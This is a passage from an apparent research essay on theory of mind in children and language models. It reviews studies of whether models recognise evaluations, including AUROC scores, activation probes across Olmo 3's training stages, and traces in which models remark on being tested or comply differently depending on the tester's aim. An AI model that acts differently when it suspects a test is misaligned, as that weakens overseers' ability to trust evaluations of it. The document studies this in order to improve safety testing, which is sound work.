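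About half of these children had four weekly 40-minute lessons on stories about misunderstandings, persuasion, jokes and double bluffs. The teacher asked what each character thought, and what they thought about each other's thoughts. The children also wrote their own stories and practised replacing mental-state verbs with synonyms. The control group read and discussed stories about physical events. Two weeks after the lessons, the trained children were better at explaining why characters acted as they did, and more of them told the polite lie. Six months later both advantages had faded.

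The result suggests that more advanced theory of mind can still affect lying years after children pass the Sally–Anne test. However, a different student teacher taught each group as a single class, so one teacher may have been more effective. The lessons also mixed conversation, second-order questions and vocabulary, so it is unclear which of them helped. Lee and Imuta found that lying is less closely related to second-order than to first-order theory of mind. In a study that Gao and colleagues cite, children who understood second-order beliefs were better at keeping up a polite lie but not significantly more likely to tell one.

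The evidence for extending the complement-syntax hypothesis to second-order beliefs is thin. The extended hypothesis is that if children need "Sally thinks that the ball is in the box" to reason about Sally's belief, they may also need "Anne thinks that Sally thinks that the ball is in the box" to reason about Anne's. When de Villiers and two colleagues asked children questions like "When did Mom think that Dad said the boy got his train?", the children seldom gave the real time, but a child can avoid that answer and still confuse what Mom thought with what Dad said. *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind* gives nested grammar a supporting role and working memory a larger one. P.H. passed second-order tasks despite his aphasia, so adults, at least, can pass them without the grammar.

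Some early results for language models were unimpressive. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, GPT-4 passed the original second-order version of the Sally–Anne test but sometimes failed when researchers reworded it. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima and Akiyama, 2025) proposes testing such abilities as part of safety evaluation. Its tasks progress from tracking what a character knows, to understanding the character's state of mind, to working out how one character sees another's mind, including when someone hides an inconvenient truth. Open models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI became less accurate as the tasks got harder. Post-training improved the models' general language understanding but tended to make them worse at the harder tasks.

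Aoshima and Akiyama conclude that none of these models can do what they call scheming reasoning. Their results don't support so strong a conclusion. A model can fail a reading test for many reasons besides lacking the ability, as Bloom and German argued about children. The three-year-olds who pointed to the empty cup show that someone who fails such a test can still mislead people. The models they tested are also well behind current ones. OpenAI's o3, for example, answered most of the HiToM questions about nested beliefs correctly.

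### Where to look for a warning sign

The language-scaffolding hypothesis is that experience with language, including complement clauses, helps build theory of mind. It is weaker than the claim that complement clauses are necessary, and it fits the evidence from children better. It also suggests an order in which a language model should acquire the abilities needed to model an evaluator's beliefs.

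Mastery of basic grammar would be a poor warning sign. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 handled most of the grammar that BLiMP tests after less than 1% of its pretraining, but failed most false-belief stories at the end of pretraining. A developer who watched for complement clauses would get a warning almost at the start of training for every model, including those that never learn to pass false-belief tests.

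If language does build the ability step by step, later steps should be more informative. Sentences that report one person's belief about another's are presumably much rarer than sentences with a single "thinks that", so a model should master them later. These rarer sentences also have the structure needed to describe what an evaluator thinks the model believes. Larger models should master them sooner because they can learn more from rare examples. The smallest OLMo 2 never became sensitive even to first-order beliefs.

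A change is also likely during post-training, which gives the model many examples of an assistant responding to a particular person who wants something. Some of those examples include reasoning about that person. A reasoning trace lets the model write down what someone believes before it acts. In Ackerman's game, capable models acted on other players' beliefs much more reliably when they had a trace or a written list of those beliefs.

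The scaffolding hypothesis therefore predicts that a model will understand nested belief reports before it can represent what an evaluator believes about it. It also predicts that post-training and traces will improve the second ability long after basic grammar has stopped improving. No published experiment seems to have tested this. The general-language account predicts nearly the same order, since nested reports are hard sentences and better models understand hard sentences better. Researchers could distinguish the two hypotheses by training two copies of one model on equal amounts of extra text, the first on text with many nested belief reports and the second on equally complex sentences about other topics. Only the scaffolding hypothesis predicts that the first copy will become better than the second at reasoning about an evaluator.

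### Telling a test from ordinary use

Researchers have so far concentrated on whether models can recognise a test. If a model behaves differently when it recognises one, its test results may be poor evidence of how it will behave in use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

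The usual measure is AUROC. A researcher gives the model some conversations from tests and some from real use, and obtains a score for how test-like the model judges each one to be. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test conversation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on 500 chat conversations. Twenty-four did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in parameters. Training a model to follow instructions raised it by 0.05 to 0.17, and on that trend a gain of 0.17 would otherwise take a model more than a hundred times larger. Some of this gain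 may only reflect that such models are better at answering questions of any kind. Reasoning before answering did not reliably improve results.

Many of these models seem to have been recognising the format of a test. Nayan and colleagues also used 5,733 prompts in which format and purpose varied independently, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622. An instruction-trained Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to chance. These drops would be expected if the model had identified the supplement question as a test from its lettered options rather than from anything about an evaluator.

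In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including several from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whether 746 records of conversations and longer tasks came from tests. They found that a question that worked well for one model could work badly for another, so they compiled a list of 20, including four from an earlier study, and selected up to five for each model. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model in each of the three companies' families did best within that family.

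These scores are not directly comparable with those of the 37 models, because the conversations and questions were different. They may also depend on which model took part in the real conversations. Every model that Li and colleagues checked rated conversations with one version of Claude as the most natural, and the identity of the participating model explained about 11% of the variation in scores. The researchers present their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, if it answers honestly.

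The AUROC scores in both studies measure only whether a model can tell that a situation is a test, which it could do very well without representing anybody's beliefs. The two abilities also seem to depend on different factors. Size and reasoning traces help models a good deal in working out other people's beliefs, but in Nayan and colleagues' study size helped little with recognising tests and reasoning did not reliably help.

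*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports a stronger effect of size, consistent across four families of open models. Both results can be right, because that study looked for evaluation awareness in the models' activations, while Nayan and colleagues measured the effect of size from the models' answers. Nayan and colleagues also examined activations, and found that the strength of the signal there did not correlate with how well a model's answers distinguished tests from real use.

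### Olmo 3 from base model to reasoning model

Heidari and colleagues studied evaluation awareness in six open models from four families, with between 7 and 49 billion parameters. To follow it through training, they tested both sizes of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, at four stages: as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning, after training on preferred responses, and after training to reason.

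They used 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. The two prompts in a pair differed only in whether the wording suggested a real user or an evaluator. In each layer of the network, they averaged the difference in activations across the pairs to get a direction, which they used to score new prompts. They then tested whether these scores could distinguish real conversations from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark.

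AUROC was above 0.7 in the best layer of every model. The distinction was already present in the Olmo 3 base models, became clearer after supervised fine-tuning and changed little after that. So a model can acquire some sensitivity to tests just by predicting text, much as OLMo 2 acquired some sensitivity to beliefs. But a network has dozens of layers, and choosing the best one inflates the result. The score was worse than chance in several layers of the Olmo models.

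The researchers also sampled three answers to each of 1,000 MASK prompts and used another model, GPT-5.4, to judge whether each answer showed any sign of awareness. The table gives the percentage that did.

| Stage of Olmo 3 | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After training on preferred responses | 2.5% | 3.8% |
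| After training to reason | 3.2% | 6.1% |

After fine-tuning, nearly all of these signs were weak or ambiguous. The judge could also mark an answer as strategically adapted to the test, the category closest to acting on an evaluator's beliefs. The larger *base* model had the highest rate of such answers, at 0.4%. A model that merely continues text seems unlikely to be more strategic than its fully trained successors, so the judge probably applied this label in error.

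What the models wrote was also nearly unrelated to the signal in their activations, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.19 and was usually no stronger than for a random direction. Yet when the researchers pushed activations towards the evaluator side, the models remarked on tests more often. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this effect grew with each training stage. In the larger model, it was strongest at the base stage, shrank after fine-tuning and partly recovered after training to reason.

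*Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) examines the 32-billion-parameter model in more detail. Bharadwaj and Kirk gave the model 444 harmful or manipulative requests from five safety benchmarks, collected eight responses to each, and counted how often the reasoning traces mentioned that it might be under test. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the traces mentioned this possibility. The rate was much higher during supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply after training on preferred responses, and rose again by about half while the model was being rewarded for solving problems with checkable answers.

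Heidari and colleagues found no such fall in the model of this size, but found a small one in the 7-billion-parameter model. The two studies used different prompts, and a harmful request may raise suspicion more often than a question about honesty. In both studies, remarks about tests are rare in the base model and more common after fine-tuning.

Bharadwaj and Kirk traced much of this to the training data. They compared the example responses for 6,735 prompts that appeared in both the fine-tuning and the preference data. DeepSeek-R1 had written the fine-tuning responses, and 21% of them mentioned the possibility of a test, compared with only 8% of the preferred responses. So Olmo 3 probably learned to write such remarks by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and then to write fewer by imitating responses that contained fewer.

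Imitation does not explain the later rise, because training with rewards for correct answers gives the model no example text to copy. Ai2 has not released the responses from that stage, so outside researchers can't easily find out what caused the rise.

This course only loosely fits the prediction that post-training and reasoning traces are the places to look, because the studies measured whether the model recognises tests or mentions them. A model trained on thousands of traces containing "this might be a test" may write that sentence without inferring who is testing it or why.

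### From a test to a tester

Some of the questions in EvalDetectBench concern the people behind a conversation. One asks about the motive for it, and another asks whether the person making the request already seems to know what a good answer looks like. On two sets of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 nearly always said that a conversation came from a test when asked about its origin, but when asked about the motive, it almost always said that someone wanted a practical task done. These answers don't necessarily contradict each other, since the tests are made from realistic tasks, but they show that a model can score highly on recognising tests without attributing the aim of testing to anyone.

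Models sometimes do attribute that aim in their reasoning traces. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates traces in which a model writes that the user is testing its ability to follow instructions from those in which it writes that the user is testing its boundaries. Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often with the first kind. How the model describes the tester's aim is therefore linked to whether it complies, which is the best evidence so far that a model represents an evaluator and not only a test. But "the user is testing my boundaries" attributes a purpose. It has no embedded clause that could be false, as "the user thinks that I cannot do this" does, and three-year-olds understand what people want well before they understand what people wrongly believe.

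A change in behaviour during a test isn't enough to show that a model is trying to influence the evaluator's beliefs. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests and 13.2% of those that mentioned a grader. Telling them that the situation was real lowered compliance even further, to 12.2%. It should have had a different effect if the models were refusing in order to impress the grader. They may have taken both introductions as signs that the request was serious. The models best at recognising tests were also the least affected by such changes in wording.

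In other settings, models can take someone else's false beliefs into account when they act. The latest ones do so in Ackerman's game, and *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4 could already work out how to mislead a burglar in a story. But in both cases the text makes clear who the other person is and what is at stake. A prompt usually doesn't mention an evaluator, so the model has to infer from it that she exists, what she has read and what she will conclude. Ackerman's models were also weakest at judging what they themselves knew, which matters when the evaluator's belief is about the model.

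Researchers could test for this ability without inviting a model to deceive anyone. An evaluator asks a question, the model answers correctly, and her next message shows that she has misread the answer. In a control version, she reads it correctly. The researcher then asks the model what the evaluator thinks it believes, and in a separate run checks whether the model corrects her unprompted. A model that could only recognise tests would treat the two versions alike. Researchers could run this test on Olmo 3's checkpoints, together with questions about nested belief reports in ordinary stories, to see which ability appears first.
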